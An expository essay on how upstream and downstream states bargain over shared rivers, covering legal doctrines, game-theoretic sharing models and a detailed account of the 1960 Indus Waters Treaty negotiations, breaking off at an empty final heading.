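# Upstream-downstream bargaining in transboundary river treaties

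## How position on a river shapes bargaining

A transboundary river is one whose basin lies in more than one state. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Rivers*, count 276 of them, which carry about 60 per cent of the world's river flow and serve some 2.8 billion people. Two Sumerian city-states made the oldest known treaty in about 2500 BCE to settle a dispute over river water, and thousands of river agreements have followed.

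A river that crosses a border flows from the upstream state into the downstream state. A state can hold different positions on different rivers. The United States, for example, is upstream of Mexico on the Colorado and downstream of Canada on the Columbia. The upstream state starts any negotiation with an advantage because it can divert, store or pollute the water before its neighbour receives it. The size of that advantage depends on each state's fallback, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement. The better its fallback, the more a state can demand.

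### Harm that runs one way

Shared natural resources are usually pictured as the common pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". Each herder gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so all of them add animals until the pasture fails. Because the damage affects them all, every herder has some reason to want limits. LeMarquand (1976), in *Politics of International River Basin Cooperation and Management*, applied this reasoning to lakes and to rivers that form a border. Only a few states share such waters, each suffers from its own pollution, and the benefits of agreement are plain to all. He cited progress in cleaning up Lake Geneva, Lake Constance and the Great Lakes. A state on a lake can also retaliate if its neighbour breaks a promise, by polluting or drawing down the same water.

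When a river crosses a border, water use upstream can harm the state downstream. Dombrowsky (2009), in *Revisiting the potential for benefit sharing in the management of trans-boundary rivers*, describes this harm as a "unidirectional externality", an effect on others that no price reflects and that the victim cannot return through the same use of the water. For example, farmers who lose irrigation water to an upstream canal cannot dry out the fields along that canal. LeMarquand concluded that an upstream state has no economic incentive to cooperate when its neighbour has no reciprocal power over it. Because upstream states do sign agreements, he inferred that the incentive must come from something other than the river.

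Few rivers fit the pure upstream-downstream case. In *Patterns of Engagement*, Dinar (2005) sorted 226 rivers shared by two states into thirteen shapes, and many of them cross a border in one place and form it in another. A dam just below a border can flood land in the upstream state, which gives the downstream state a little leverage. Neighbours may also share several rivers, with each state upstream on some and downstream on others.

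Some of what an upstream state does also benefits its downstream neighbour. A dam that stores floodwater for electricity protects towns below it, and Dombrowsky uses dams to show when a downstream state has reason to contribute. Suppose a dam is worth 1 to the upstream state after costs and 0.5 to its neighbour. The upstream state will build it anyway, so the neighbour can wait and pay nothing. A different design might be worth 0.5 upstream and 1.5 downstream. Both states would gain if the neighbour paid between 0.5 and 1 for the change. A third dam might lose the upstream state 0.5 and be worth 2 downstream. The upstream state will build it only if its neighbour contributes, and their agreement needs no outside enforcement because neither state gains by pulling out. The states can make any of these bargains without settling who owns the water, but a bargain over taking water requires them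 to settle ownership, on which upstream and downstream states have long made incompatible claims.

### What each side claims in law

Upstream states have claimed absolute sovereignty, the right to do as they like with water on their own territory. The best-known version is the Harmon doctrine, named after Judson Harmon, the US attorney general who set it out in 1895. Mexico had complained the previous year that American farmers were taking so much water from the Rio Grande that communities around Ciudad Juárez faced ruin. Harmon replied that every nation's sovereignty within its own territory is absolute and that only its own consent can limit it. In his view, the United States had agreed by treaty only to keep the river navigable.

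Criddle and Fox-Decent point out that the same argument works equally well for Mexico, which was also sovereign and could claim that nobody might interrupt the river's flow through its land. This opposite doctrine, which lawyers call absolute territorial integrity, gives the downstream state a right to undisturbed flow. Both doctrines follow from the same idea of sovereignty, but they cannot both hold on one river.

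The United States kept negotiating rather than relying on Harmon's opinion. In a 1906 treaty, it agreed to deliver 60,000 acre-feet of water a year to Mexico, which waived its claims for earlier diversions. According to LeMarquand, Washington dropped the doctrine in later talks with Mexico and Canada because it was the downstream state on many of the rivers concerned. A state that makes an extreme claim as the upstream party on one river gives its neighbours an argument to use against it on rivers where it is downstream.

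The Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957 tested a downstream state's claim to undisturbed flow. France planned to send water from a lake in the Pyrenees through a hydroelectric plant and return it by tunnel to the river that flows on into Spain. Spain argued that an 1866 treaty required its consent. The tribunal refused Spain a veto, reasoning that a veto would let a downstream state block any work in its neighbour's territory. But it also held that France had to consult Spain, negotiate in good faith and try to reconcile Spain's interests with its own, and it found that France had done so.

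Modern law lies between the two extremes and relies on two rules. Equitable use entitles each state to a reasonable and equitable share of a shared river's uses. The rule of no significant harm requires each state to take appropriate measures to avoid causing significant harm to the other states that share the river. These rules can conflict. Suppose farmers downstream have irrigated for a century and the upstream state now wants to dig its first canal. Equitable use may well entitle the upstream state to some of the water, while the harm rule supports the farmers. McIntyre observes in *Reconciling the Interests of Upstream and Downstream Riparian States* that upstream states therefore tend to rely on equitable use and downstream states on the duty to prevent harm.

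The UN Watercourses Convention of 1997, in force since 2014, contains both rules. Article 5 requires equitable use, judged by factors that include the river's natural characteristics, each state's social and economic needs, the effects of one state's use on another, and conservation. Article 7 requires states to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm. If such harm occurs anyway, the state that caused it must act to remove or reduce it, with due regard to equitable use, and discuss compensation where appropriate. Dinar reports legal scholar Stephen McCaffrey's view that Article 5 therefore takes priority, so the Convention forbids unreasonable harm and allows some harm that is significant but reasonable. The Convention also requires states to exchange data, give notice of planned works, consult, and settle disputes peacefully.

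The Convention binds only the states that have joined it, and it doesn't specify how much water each of them should get. Barrett (1994), in *Conflict and cooperation in managing international water resources*, noted that nobody has clearly defined what equitable use implies, and that no third party can impose a settlement on sovereign states as a federal government can on its provinces. LeMarquand thought that law gave the victim an opening position in a negotiation and little more. That seems too dismissive, given how consistently states have moved away from the extreme doctrines, but they still decide how to divide the water by bargaining.

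### A two-state example

In a simple example, only two states share a river basin, as in about two-thirds of international basins by Dombrowsky's figures. Ten units of water rise in the upstream state. Either state can use them, and *x* units are worth 10*x* − *x*²/2 to whichever state has them. Returns diminish because the first units go to the best land. Those units are worth almost 10 each, while the last of the ten adds very little.

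| Units kept upstream | Units released | Worth upstream | Worth downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 8 | 2 | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 48 | 66 |

Without a deal, the upstream state takes all the water and gets a benefit of 50, while the downstream state gets nothing. These are their fallbacks. An equal split would raise the total benefit to 75, the most any division can achieve. *Sharing Transboundary Rivers Fairly and Efficiently* (Moller 2004) proves that an equal split maximizes the total for any two identical states with diminishing returns, because moving a little water from the state with more to the state with less adds more benefit than it takes away. If water were more productive in one state than in the other, the best division would no longer be equal.

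The upstream state will not release five units for nothing, since it would drop from 50 to 37.5. It needs a side payment, meaning money or goods that one state gives another so that both benefit from an agreement. The downstream state gains 37.5 from the water, so any payment between 12.5 and 37.5 leaves both states better off. Theory alone does not determine the amount within that range. If they divide the joint gain of 25 evenly, the payment is 25, and the upstream state ends with 62.5 and the downstream state with 12.5.

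Splitting the gains evenly is a common assumption, and here it makes the payment equal to half the difference between the two fallbacks. With fallbacks of 50 upstream and 0 downstream, the payment is 25. Raising the downstream state's fallback or lowering the upstream state's reduces the payment.

A legal right can change the states' fallbacks. If the downstream state holds an enforceable right to half the river, both fallbacks are 37.5, and no payment is due because each state already has its efficient share of five units. If the downstream state holds a right to all ten units, the upstream state has to pay 25 to get five of them back. The water is divided equally in every case, and only the payment changes. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that where rights are clear and bargaining costs little, the parties will find the efficient use of a resource whoever holds the right to it,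 and the right determines who pays whom.

Dombrowsky matches Coase's two starting points to the two extreme doctrines. Absolute sovereignty gives the right to the state that does the harm, and undisturbed flow gives it to the victim. On an international river, however, no court or legislature assigns the right at the start, so the states have to bargain over the right and the water at the same time, often without knowing what the water is worth to the other side. Dombrowsky sees three ways this can end. The downstream state may accept the existing position and pay. It may refuse to accept it while the upstream state insists, in which case there is no deal and the gain of 25 is lost. Or both may accept limited rights and share the river. In the example, an equal split without payment would leave the upstream state 12.5 worse off, so narrow self-interest cannot explain why it would agree. It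 would need a reason beyond its gains from the river, such as respect for law or a wish for good relations.

In 1994, Barrett extended the same question to three states. According to Moller's summary, he worked out which divisions of the gains would be stable, meaning that no state or group of states could do better alone, first under absolute sovereignty and then under undisturbed flow. He used the Shapley value to pick one division from the stable set. It gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties might join. With two states and the numbers above, the upstream state adds 50 if it joins first and 75 if it joins second, for an average of 62.5, which again implies a payment of 25.

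### Threats, war and broken promises

A downstream state without a recognised right may still be able to harm an upstream state that refuses a deal. Suppose that if talks fail it closes its border to the upstream state's goods, at a cost of 10 to its neighbour and 4 to itself. The fallbacks become 40 for the upstream state and −4 for the downstream state, and the payment falls from 25 to 22. The reduction is half the difference between the two costs, so a threat that hurts both states equally leaves the payment unchanged, and one that hurts the downstream state more raises it. The upstream state must also believe the threat, and it has reason to doubt it, because once talks have failed, closing the border would cost the downstream state 4 and bring it no water.

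van den Brink and Nevrekar (2020), in *Peaceful Agreements to Share a River*, consider the gravest threat of all. In their model neighbouring states either agree on a division of the water or fight over it. The chance of winning depends on how much each has already spent on its armed forces, and a downstream state that wins takes all the water its neighbour had. No money changes hands. Put into the present example, suppose the downstream state would win one war in four. War is then worth 37.5 to the upstream state on average and 12.5 to its neighbour. The upstream state does at least as well in peace if it keeps five units or more, and the downstream state does if it receives about 1.3 units or more. Every division between those limits suits both better than fighting.

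Van den Brink and Nevrekar prove that, whatever the military balance, there is a range of water divisions that both states would accept rather than fight, provided that water has diminishing returns. This is because a guaranteed share is then worth at least as much as an all-or-nothing gamble with the same expected amount of water. Where in the range the states settle depends on who makes the offers. In one version of the model, which relies on the Harmon doctrine, the upstream state can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the downstream state gets just enough to keep it from fighting.

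The result assumes that both states know and agree on the odds of winning a war, and that each trusts the other to honour the division afterwards. A government that overrates its army may refuse every offer in the range. Under these assumptions, military strength can obtain water without a war by changing what each state can expect if talks fail.

Honouring the division is also difficult. In a single exchange, the upstream state does better by keeping the water and the downstream state by keeping its money, whatever the other does. Because both expect this, the deal never starts. Barrett concluded that river treaties must be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must find it worthwhile to comply year after year with nobody to compel it.

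Repeating the deal each year can give the upstream state a reason to keep its word. Suppose the downstream state pays 25 at the start of each year, and a single breach ends the arrangement permanently. An upstream state that takes the payment and keeps all ten units gets 75 that year instead of 62.5, but only 50 in every later year. It gains 12.5 once and loses 12.5 every year after that. If a benefit next year is worth a fraction *d* of the same benefit now, the future losses add up to 12.5 × *d*/(1 − *d*), which equals the gain from cheating when *d* is one half. The upstream state therefore keeps its word only if *d* is at least one half.

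If payment fell due after the water arrived, the downstream state would be the one tempted to default, since it would save 25 and lose only 12.5 a year afterwards. To keep paying, it would need to value next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. Dombrowsky suggests exchanging partial payments for partial releases, and increasing both as long as each side performs. Monthly instalments similarly limit what either state can gain by cheating to one month's worth. A government that expects to lose office soon, or fears that its neighbour will, may still cheat for the immediate gain.

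### Ambec and Sprumont's answer

The most influential formal alternative to dividing the gain evenly comes from Ambec and Sprumont (2002), in *Sharing a river*. They look for a fair division of water and money among any number of states along a river. Under their approach, every group of states should end up with at least what it could achieve with the water it controls, but no more than it could achieve if it had the river to itself.

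In the two-state example, the upstream state controls all ten units and can get 50 by using them itself, so it must get at least 50. It would also get 50 if there were no downstream state, so it can get no more than that. Its 50 consists of 37.5 from the five units it keeps and a payment of 12.5, which exactly covers its loss from giving up the other five. The downstream state gets the remaining 25, which is the whole gain from the agreement. On a longer river, the rule gives each state the amount its presence adds to the total that the states above it could reach by themselves.

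The calculation requires that money count one for one against the benefits of water and that each extra unit of water bring less benefit than the last. Ambec and Sprumont also assumed that more water is always worth having, but Ambec and Ehlers (2008), in *Sharing a river among satiable agents*, showed that the rule still works when a state can have enough, as it can here at ten units. The assumptions about entitlement are more contentious. van den Brink, Estévez-Fernández and colleagues (2011), in *Independence Axioms for Water Allocation*, trace the floor to the Harmon doctrine, which makes each state the owner of the water that enters the river on its territory. They trace the ceiling to the doctrine of undisturbed flow, under which every state may aspire to all the water that originates in its own territory or upstream. These aspirations overlap, so they cannot all be met. Ambec and Sprumont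 reason that since no single state is to blame for this, every state should bear part of the shortfall and none should end up above its aspiration.

International law rejects both doctrines, and it is not obvious that combining them is fairer than using either alone. If the upstream state does not own all ten units, its floor of 50 has no basis. If it does own them, it is hard to see why it should give up half and be paid only its costs, when there is no gain without its consent. Van den Brink and colleagues derive several rival rules from different axioms, showing how much the outcome depends on the choice of principle. One of these, the upstream incremental solution, is the mirror image of Ambec and Sprumont's. In the example, it sets the payment at 37.5 and leaves the downstream state with nothing.

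A payment of 12.5 also leaves the upstream state no better off than it would be without the agreement. It would lose nothing in later years by cheating now, so even a very patient state would have no incentive to comply. Ambec and Sprumont's rule is best read as a claim about fairness under stated entitlements, and it is a weak forecast of what an upstream government would sign or continue to observe.

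### What downstream states bargain with

The fallback of 50 depends on the upstream state being able to use ten units, and many upstream states cannot. A poor mountain country without dams or canals lets most of its water flow downstream. This gives weight to prior use. Moller remarks that using a river first can matter more than being upstream, citing the Nile, where Egypt built its waterworks long before the states above it. Early use supports farms and cities that a later diversion would harm, which gives the early user a claim under the rule of no significant harm.

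An upstream state that needs foreign loans for a dam can have its plans delayed by a downstream neighbour with allies among the lenders. The World Bank, for instance, requires borrowers planning works on an international river to ensure that the other states on it are notified. A downstream state that can delay finance strengthens its bargaining position by limiting what its neighbour can achieve without an agreement.

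Armed force and economic weight affect bargaining more directly. Dinar discusses the political scientist Miriam Lowi's thesis that cooperation is most likely when the dominant state in a basin is downstream and badly needs the water, because it then has the motive and the means to bring about an agreement. Dinar doubts that strength decides the outcome. A weak upstream state still controls the dam sites and can use the water first, and a strong neighbour may find it cheaper to pay for cooperation than to compel it.

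A downstream state has leverage when the upstream state depends on its markets or trade routes. Landlocked Nepal is upstream of India on tributaries of the Ganges, and most of its trade passes through Indian ports. Such leverage can also worsen a dispute before it helps to settle one. In Central Asia, the downstream states had fuel. Luterbacher and Mamatkhanov (2007), in *Water and Mountains, Upstream and Downstream Relationships*, describe how Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan began charging market prices for coal and gas after the Soviet Union broke up. Kyrgyzstan could not afford these prices and generated more hydroelectricity instead, which left less water for irrigation downstream.

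Payment is the simplest bargaining tool. Barrett notes that on the Rhine, the Netherlands agreed to pay part of the cost of a clean-up upstream. On the Colorado, it was the upstream country that paid. Water reaching Mexico had become too salty for its farms, and in 1973 the United States, though far stronger, agreed to bear the whole cost of fixing the problem. LeMarquand calls the desalting plant it chose highly uneconomic. He attributes the decision to Washington's wish to avoid looking like a bully in Latin America and to build goodwill for talks on trade, migrant labour and drugs. The dispute had been with officials for eleven years, and it progressed after Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría, described it to the US Congress in 1972 as the most delicate problem between the two countries. Mexico couldn't control the river, but it could make the dispute awkward for a US government that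 wanted other things from it.

### Why states dislike paying for water

Dinar found that payments between states are common in river agreements generally but absent from most of those that divide quantities of water, even though a payment, such as the one of 25, can leave both states better off. States are reluctant partly for moral reasons. A government that believes it already owns half the river sees the payment as rent on its own property, and international law encourages that belief by rejecting absolute sovereignty.

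Downstream states also have sound strategic reasons to refuse to pay. Dinar infers from the payments in a treaty which state held the right. If the downstream state pays its neighbour to stop polluting, the two have in effect agreed that the neighbour had a right to pollute. In the example, a downstream state that pays ends each year with 12.5, while one with a recognised right to half ends with 37.5. A state that holds out forgoes 12.5 a year, but winning recognition would bring it 25 a year more than paying from then on. A government that expects its claim to prevail before long may therefore rationally turn down a deal that would help it now. Dombrowsky adds that paying can earn a state a reputation as a weak negotiator, and that the prospect of payment may tempt the upstream state to announce diversions it never meant to make and then charge for abandoning them.

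Issue linkage can avoid some of these problems by settling two or more matters in one bargain, so that a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. The downstream state might offer cheaper transit, a trade concession or support in an unrelated negotiation, and the upstream state might release water in return. Dombrowsky treats such a concession as a side payment in kind, which spares the downstream government the loss of face in handing over money. Linkage does not settle who owns the water, and either side can raise that question again when circumstances change.

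## How India and Pakistan reached the Indus Waters Treaty

India is upstream of Pakistan on the Indus river system. The two countries signed the Indus Waters Treaty on 19 September 1960, after nine years of bargaining and with a great deal of help from other countries. India gained three rivers, accepted limits on its use of three others, and paid towards the canals and dams that Pakistan needed as a result. Money therefore flowed from the upstream state to the downstream state, the reverse of the two-state example.

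The Indus system consists of the Indus and five large tributaries. The treaty calls the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab the western rivers, and the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej the eastern rivers. According to the Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025), a ruling by one of the outside bodies that the treaty provides for, the western rivers carried an average of about 141 billion cubic metres (bcm) a year between 1922 and 1961, while the eastern rivers brought about 26 bcm to the Pakistani border.

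### The closure of 1948

Under British rule, a large canal network spread across the basin in the early 1900s. The Secretary of State for India in London, and later the Government of India, decided water disputes between provinces. Partition in 1947 removed that common authority and left the upper reaches of the six rivers in India or Indian-administered territory, and their lower reaches in Pakistan.

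Partition divided the Punjab into East Punjab in India and West Punjab in Pakistan. The two provinces made a temporary agreement to share the water. The agreement expired on 31 March 1948, and the next day East Punjab stopped the flow into canals that served West Punjab.

India and Pakistan reached an agreement on 4 May, and the water returned. The agreement recorded both sides' claims without resolving them. East Punjab held that it owned all the water in its rivers, much as Harmon had argued for the United States, and West Punjab held that international law and equity gave it a right to a share. West Punjab also agreed to deposit in escrow a sum that India's prime minister would set. Pakistan later said that it had accepted these terms under duress. Its account is in *The Travaux Préparatoires and Circumstances of Conclusion of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2024), which Pakistan's lawyers submitted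 to the Court of Arbitration. This history of the negotiations presents one party's case, but it draws heavily on letters and minutes in the World Bank's archives.

For the next three years, Pakistan tried to negotiate a permanent settlement or take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but India refused to go to court. According to Pakistan's pleading, the Pakistani government suspected India of prolonging the talks until it had finished new canals that could use the water. Delay did favour India in one respect, because each new canal left it better off if the talks failed.

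### The World Bank's offer

In February 1951, David Lilienthal visited both countries. He had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that developed a river basin spread over seven states. That August, he published "Another 'Korea' in the Making?" in the American magazine *Collier's*. He wrote that if India permanently shut off the water, 20 million acres in Pakistan would dry up within a week and tens of millions of people would starve. He added that India had never threatened this but had the power to do it. One Indian dam he visited could store the whole flow of the Sutlej for a year.

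Lilienthal proposed that India first confirm Pakistan's existing use of water. The two countries would then develop the basin jointly, as engineers would if no border crossed it. His friend Eugene Black, the president of the World Bank, offered the Bank's help in September, and both governments accepted. The Bank became the broker, an outsider that helps the parties reach a deal by proposing terms, financing them or applying pressure.

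In November, Black set out three principles for the talks. The first was that the basin had enough water to sustain all existing uses and meet both countries' further needs. The second was that the countries should develop the basin cooperatively, as a single unit. The third was that they should treat the problem as a practical one, leaving aside politics, past negotiations and past claims. This allowed each government to negotiate without first giving up the legal position it had taken in 1948.

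The governments also agreed that neither would reduce the other's supplies for existing uses while the cooperative work continued. Pakistan therefore kept its water while the talks lasted and had less reason than India to hurry. In 1957, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, complained to Black about the lack of progress.

### Why joint management failed

Engineers from both countries and the Bank first met as a working party in May 1952. They agreed on how much usable water the rivers held. They also agreed that existing uses must continue and that the two countries should share any surplus equitably. They could not agree on a plan for the basin, so in October 1953 each country submitted its own. After amendments, the plans divided the usable supply as follows, in million acre-feet (MAF) a year (1 MAF is about 1.23 bcm).

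| Plan | To India | To Pakistan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's | 29 | 90 | 119 |
| Pakistan's | 15.5 | 102.5 | 118 |

The two sides were about 13 million acre-feet apart, or roughly a ninth of the water. They disagreed more deeply about where the water should come from. Pakistan wanted its canals to go on drawing from the rivers that already fed them. It also counted as existing uses some allocations approved before partition but never delivered. India counted only what the canals had actually drawn and proposed to supply that amount from different rivers. New canals would carry water from the western rivers to farmers in Pakistan who relied on the Sutlej, and India would keep the Sutlej.

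In February 1954, the Bank concluded that the working party had reached a dead end. It found that even full development of the basin would not meet all the needs of the area, which undercut the first of Black's principles. It also doubted that two sovereign states could run an efficient joint administration. Lilienthal's model was a valley within one country, where seven states shared a federal government. On the Indus, joint management would have required India and Pakistan to agree each season on how much water to store and release, and to trust each other to do it.

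### Dividing the rivers instead of the water

On 5 February 1954, the World Bank proposed to give each country whole rivers. Pakistan would have the western rivers, apart from a small amount of Jhelum water already in use in Kashmir. India would have the eastern rivers after a transition period, during which it would keep supplying the Pakistani canals that depended on them. Each country would build and pay for its own works, but India would also help pay for the canals Pakistan needed to replace its lost supplies, in proportion to the benefit India received.

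The Bank's stated aim in dividing the rivers was to "avoid control by India over waters on which Pakistan will be dependent". It expected the division to reduce friction, spare both countries a costly joint administration, and let each develop its rivers without the other's permission. The two plans had disagreed over whether Pakistan's existing uses had to be supplied from the same rivers. The Bank accepted India's position that those uses had to continue but could be supplied from other rivers. It also sided with Pakistan in denying India the share of the western rivers that India's plan had claimed.

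The division made India more independent than Pakistan. The western rivers pass through Indian-held territory before they reach Pakistan, so Pakistan's share depended on an Indian promise to let them flow. The Bank called such a promise essential for the Chenab, which India could have diverted before it reached Kashmir.

India accepted the proposal within seven weeks, asking only to protect existing uses and minor future ones in Jammu and Kashmir. Pakistan took almost six months. Its prime minister, Mohammed Ali, objected that losing the eastern rivers would permanently harm a vital interest, and he doubted that the western rivers could replace them. In July, Pakistan accepted the proposal as a basis for agreement, on condition that the western rivers proved sufficient and that India paid for replacement works to the extent of its benefit.

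Pakistan's doubts about the supply were justified. At Pakistan's urging, the Bank consulted a New York engineering firm, Tippetts-Abbett-McCarthy-Stratton, which found that link canals alone would leave regular shortages in the winter growing season. In May 1956, the Bank therefore added storage reservoirs on the western rivers to its proposal. With reservoirs, the division could work, but it would cost far more than with canals alone.

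### Who paid for the division

To replace water from the eastern rivers, Pakistan had to carry water across the country from the western ones. The *Indus Basin Development Fund Agreement* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1962), a financing agreement signed on the same day as the treaty, listed projects including eight link canals, a dam on the Jhelum with 4.75 million acre-feet of usable storage and a dam on the Indus with 4.2 million acre-feet. Besides replacement works, the list covered new irrigation, hydroelectric power, and wells and drains to protect waterlogged land. The World Bank called the replacement works the largest programme of their kind in the world.

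The 1954 proposal had left India's contribution to be calculated from its benefits, with arbitration if the parties disagreed. The treaty replaced this with a fixed sum of £62.06 million, about $174 million, in ten equal annual instalments. India paid it into the Indus Basin Development Fund, which the World Bank administered. The other contributors made these commitments in 1960:

| Contributor | Commitment |
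|---|---|
| United States | Grant of $177 million, loan of up to $70 million, and grants or loans in rupees worth $235 million |
| United Kingdom | Grant of £20.86 million |
| West Germany | Grant of DM 126 million |
| Canada | Grant of C$22.1 million |
| Australia | Grant of £A6.965 million |
| New Zealand | Grant of £NZ1 million |
| World Bank | Loan of up to $80 million |
| Pakistan | £440,000, and rupees worth £9.85 million |

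Including India's payment, the fund totaled about $900 million. The United States provided more than half and India about a fifth. A supplementary agreement added more in 1964. The Court of Arbitration puts the contributions at $541 million from the United States, $315 million from the other five donor governments and $150 million in World Bank loans.

This money made agreement possible because neither country was ready to pay the full cost of moving Pakistan's water supply from one set of rivers to another. According to the fund agreement's preamble, the promised assistance influenced Pakistan's decision to conclude the treaty.

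The timing of the payments also reduced the risk of default. During the transition period, from April 1960 to March 1970, India kept delivering water from the eastern rivers and paid its instalments while Pakistan built the replacement works, so neither side had to meet all its obligations before the other did. This resembles Dombrowsky's suggestion of exchanging partial payments for partial releases. Pakistan also had a financial reason to finish on time. The Bank held part of India's money in reserve to pay India if Pakistan asked for a longer transition, and Pakistan would receive whatever remained. Pakistan completed the replacement works on schedule, although the Tarbela Dam on the Indus did not begin operating until 1975.

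### The argument over hydropower

The Bank's 1954 proposal did not deal with Indian hydropower on the western rivers. In July 1957, India wrote that nothing in the settlement should restrict this hydropower, because generating electricity does not consume water. Pakistan replied that a dam can change when water arrives even if all of it arrives eventually, and that crops need water at particular times. Ghulam Mueenuddin, who led Pakistan's delegation, wrote that as the downstream state, Pakistan alone was vulnerable to interference. He wanted to rule out any works that made interference possible, whatever India intended to do with them.

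Relations worsened in 1958. Pakistan believed India was threatening to cut off the eastern rivers by 1962, whether or not the replacement works were ready. Pakistan also blamed India for a severe water shortage, which India denied causing. The Bank sent a team to investigate, but the team seems to have reached no firm conclusion.

The Bank then put pressure on Pakistan. In 1959, Pakistani officials told Black and his vice-president, William Iliff, that they could not accept any Indian plants on the western rivers. Black and Iliff refused to support them because a ban would leave the upper rivers' hydroelectric potential permanently unused. At talks in London that August and September, Pakistan dropped its demand for a ban and concentrated on limiting what India could build. The Bank and India had worked out a formula that separated limits on a plant's design from limits on its operation.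 Mueenuddin objected to it, reporting home that Pakistan did not want works "which gave India the power to hurt us". An operating rule works only if the operator follows it every day, whereas a dam built without low gates cannot release the water stored below its outlets.

In August 1959, India also asked for storage on the western rivers, which nearly ended the talks. At the Bank's request, Mueenuddin persuaded Pakistan's president to reserve judgement so that work on the main text could continue. The two sides argued over the storage figures until April 1960, when a full draft of the hydropower rules appeared in the Bank's files without explanation. Pakistan's pleading suggests that the Bank may have written it alone to break the deadlock.

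The gap in the files was partly deliberate. Davidson Sommers, then the Bank's general counsel, recalled that Black thought difficult negotiations went better if people wrote little down. At one meeting, the Bank's representative took no notes so that a Pakistani delegate could speak freely. Keeping few records gave the negotiators room to change their positions, but it left later tribunals with little evidence of what they had meant by the technical terms the compromise depended on.

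### The terms of the treaty

The treaty gives India unrestricted use of the eastern rivers, and since 1970 Pakistan has had no claim to any release from them. Pakistan may take limited amounts where the Ravi and Sutlej pass through its territory before they cross the border for the last time. On the western rivers, India must let all the water flow to Pakistan, except for domestic use, uses that consume no water, some farming and hydropower.

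The treaty allows India to build up to 3.6 million acre-feet (MAF) of storage on the western rivers, divided by river and purpose. That is about 3 per cent of the rivers' annual flow before the treaty. India may also irrigate 701,000 acres more than it did in 1960, but only 270,000 of these until it builds storage and releases 0.5 MAF from it each year. In a note with figures for 2011–12, India's Ministry of Water Resources reported that the country had built none of the permitted storage and was irrigating about 142,000 acres more than in 1960, roughly half of what it could add without storage.

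The treaty has separate rules for run-of-river plants, which are hydroelectric plants that use the river's flow with little stored water. India may build any number of these plants if they follow the rules in Annexure D. Each plant may hold back a small volume of water, called pondage, to even out its daily or weekly output, but no more than twice the amount needed for firm power. Firm power is the output that the river can sustain at its lowest average flow. Engineers find this flow by averaging up to 25 years of records for each ten-day period of the year and taking the lowest result.

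Other rules limit how far an operator can empty the reservoir. The turbine intakes must be as high as satisfactory and economical operation allows. Similar rules apply to spillway gates, which release floodwater, and to any lower outlets. An operator cannot release water below the lowest opening, so high openings reduce the volume that India could suddenly release, or withhold while refilling. They also make it harder to flush out the silt that Himalayan rivers carry, and a reservoir that fills with silt stops being useful. The treaty's standard of "sound and economical design" does not specify how to balance limiting India's control of the water against removing silt.

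Annexure D also requires a plant to release as much water as it receives over any seven-day period. At most sites, its release in any 24 hours must be between 30 and 130 per cent of the inflow. India must send Pakistan specified design information at least six months before it begins construction, and Pakistan then has three months to object.

Each country must regularly supply the other with data on river flows and water use. Each also appoints a commissioner, and the two commissioners form the Permanent Indus Commission. It meets at least once a year, tours the rivers every five years and inspects sites when either commissioner asks. The commission held its 118th meeting in May 2022. An earlier draft would have given a commission the power to review and decide on Indian projects, but the commission in the final treaty can act only when both commissioners agree.

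When India and Pakistan disagree, technical questions on a list specified in the treaty go to a Neutral Expert, an engineer whose decisions bind both states on matters within his competence. Other disputes, and any that the expert considers outside his role, can go to a Court of Arbitration. The court normally has seven members, according to its *Award on the Competence of the Court* (2023). Each state appoints two, and a chairman, an engineer and an international lawyer are chosen through a neutral procedure. The World Bank, which has a part in these appointments, signed the treaty only for this and a few other specified functions and did not undertake to enforce it.

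Two further clauses protect the bargain. Under the first, neither state can gain a right to water by using it in breach of the treaty, however long the use continues, so neither can build up a claim from prior use like Egypt's on the Nile. Under the second, the treaty stays in force until both states ratify another treaty ending it, so neither can withdraw unilaterally. The text has no provision for suspension, although India announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty.

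### Why the upstream state agreed

India could physically have kept the eastern rivers without Pakistan's consent, as East Punjab had shown in 1948. The best-supported explanation for why it signed is that the treaty gave it undisputed control of their water. India had claimed all of the eastern rivers in its 1953 plan and was already building dams and canals to use them. The rivers' average flow at the Pakistani border fell from about 26 bcm a year before the treaty to about 10 bcm between 1962 and 1992, and about 3 bcm over the next three decades.

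India gave up less on the western rivers than their size suggests. The Bank's proposal identified only the Chenab as a river from which India could divert substantial quantities of water. India also kept the right to generate electricity on these rivers, and a Court of Arbitration observed in 2013 that India might not have signed the treaty without this right.

India paid $174 million and waited ten years for unrestricted use of the eastern rivers partly because it had accepted in its own plan that Pakistan's existing uses must continue. Lilienthal recalled India's chief engineering adviser, A. N. Khosla, telling him that Nehru did not intend to build the well-being of East Punjab on misery in West Punjab. The remark is second-hand, but India's plan is consistent with it. Dinar's reading of payments also suggests that, by paying for replacement works, India in effect acknowledged that Pakistan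 had some claim to the water it was losing.

Finance better explains why Pakistan signed the treaty than why India did. The fund spent its money in Pakistan, and India paid into it. India benefited indirectly, because without the donors Pakistan would probably have demanded a much larger contribution from India or refused to give up the eastern rivers.

Cold War interests may explain why the donors were so generous. Lilienthal's title compared the dispute with Korea, where American troops were then fighting, and the donor governments were the United States and its allies. Their stated reasons in the United Nations Treaty Series text are the region's economic development, peace and stability. A donor worried only about a war between India and Pakistan could have given the same reasons, so they are weak evidence that competition with the Soviet Union motivated the donors. The donors' money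 made the terms affordable, but India still had to decide that they were worth accepting.

Fear of war is harder to assess. The two countries were already fighting over Kashmir when the canals closed, and Lilienthal met Pakistanis so angry about the water that he thought them ready to fight with their bare hands. In van den Brink and Nevrekar's model, the prospect of war can win water for a downstream state. But a government yielding to that threat would probably reduce its demands, and India's grew. In 1954 it asked for minor local uses in Kashmir, by 1957 it wanted unrestricted hydropower, and by 1959 it also wanted storage. Fear of war may have discouraged India from simply taking the eastern rivers, but there is little sign that it determined the terms.

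### Complaints on both sides

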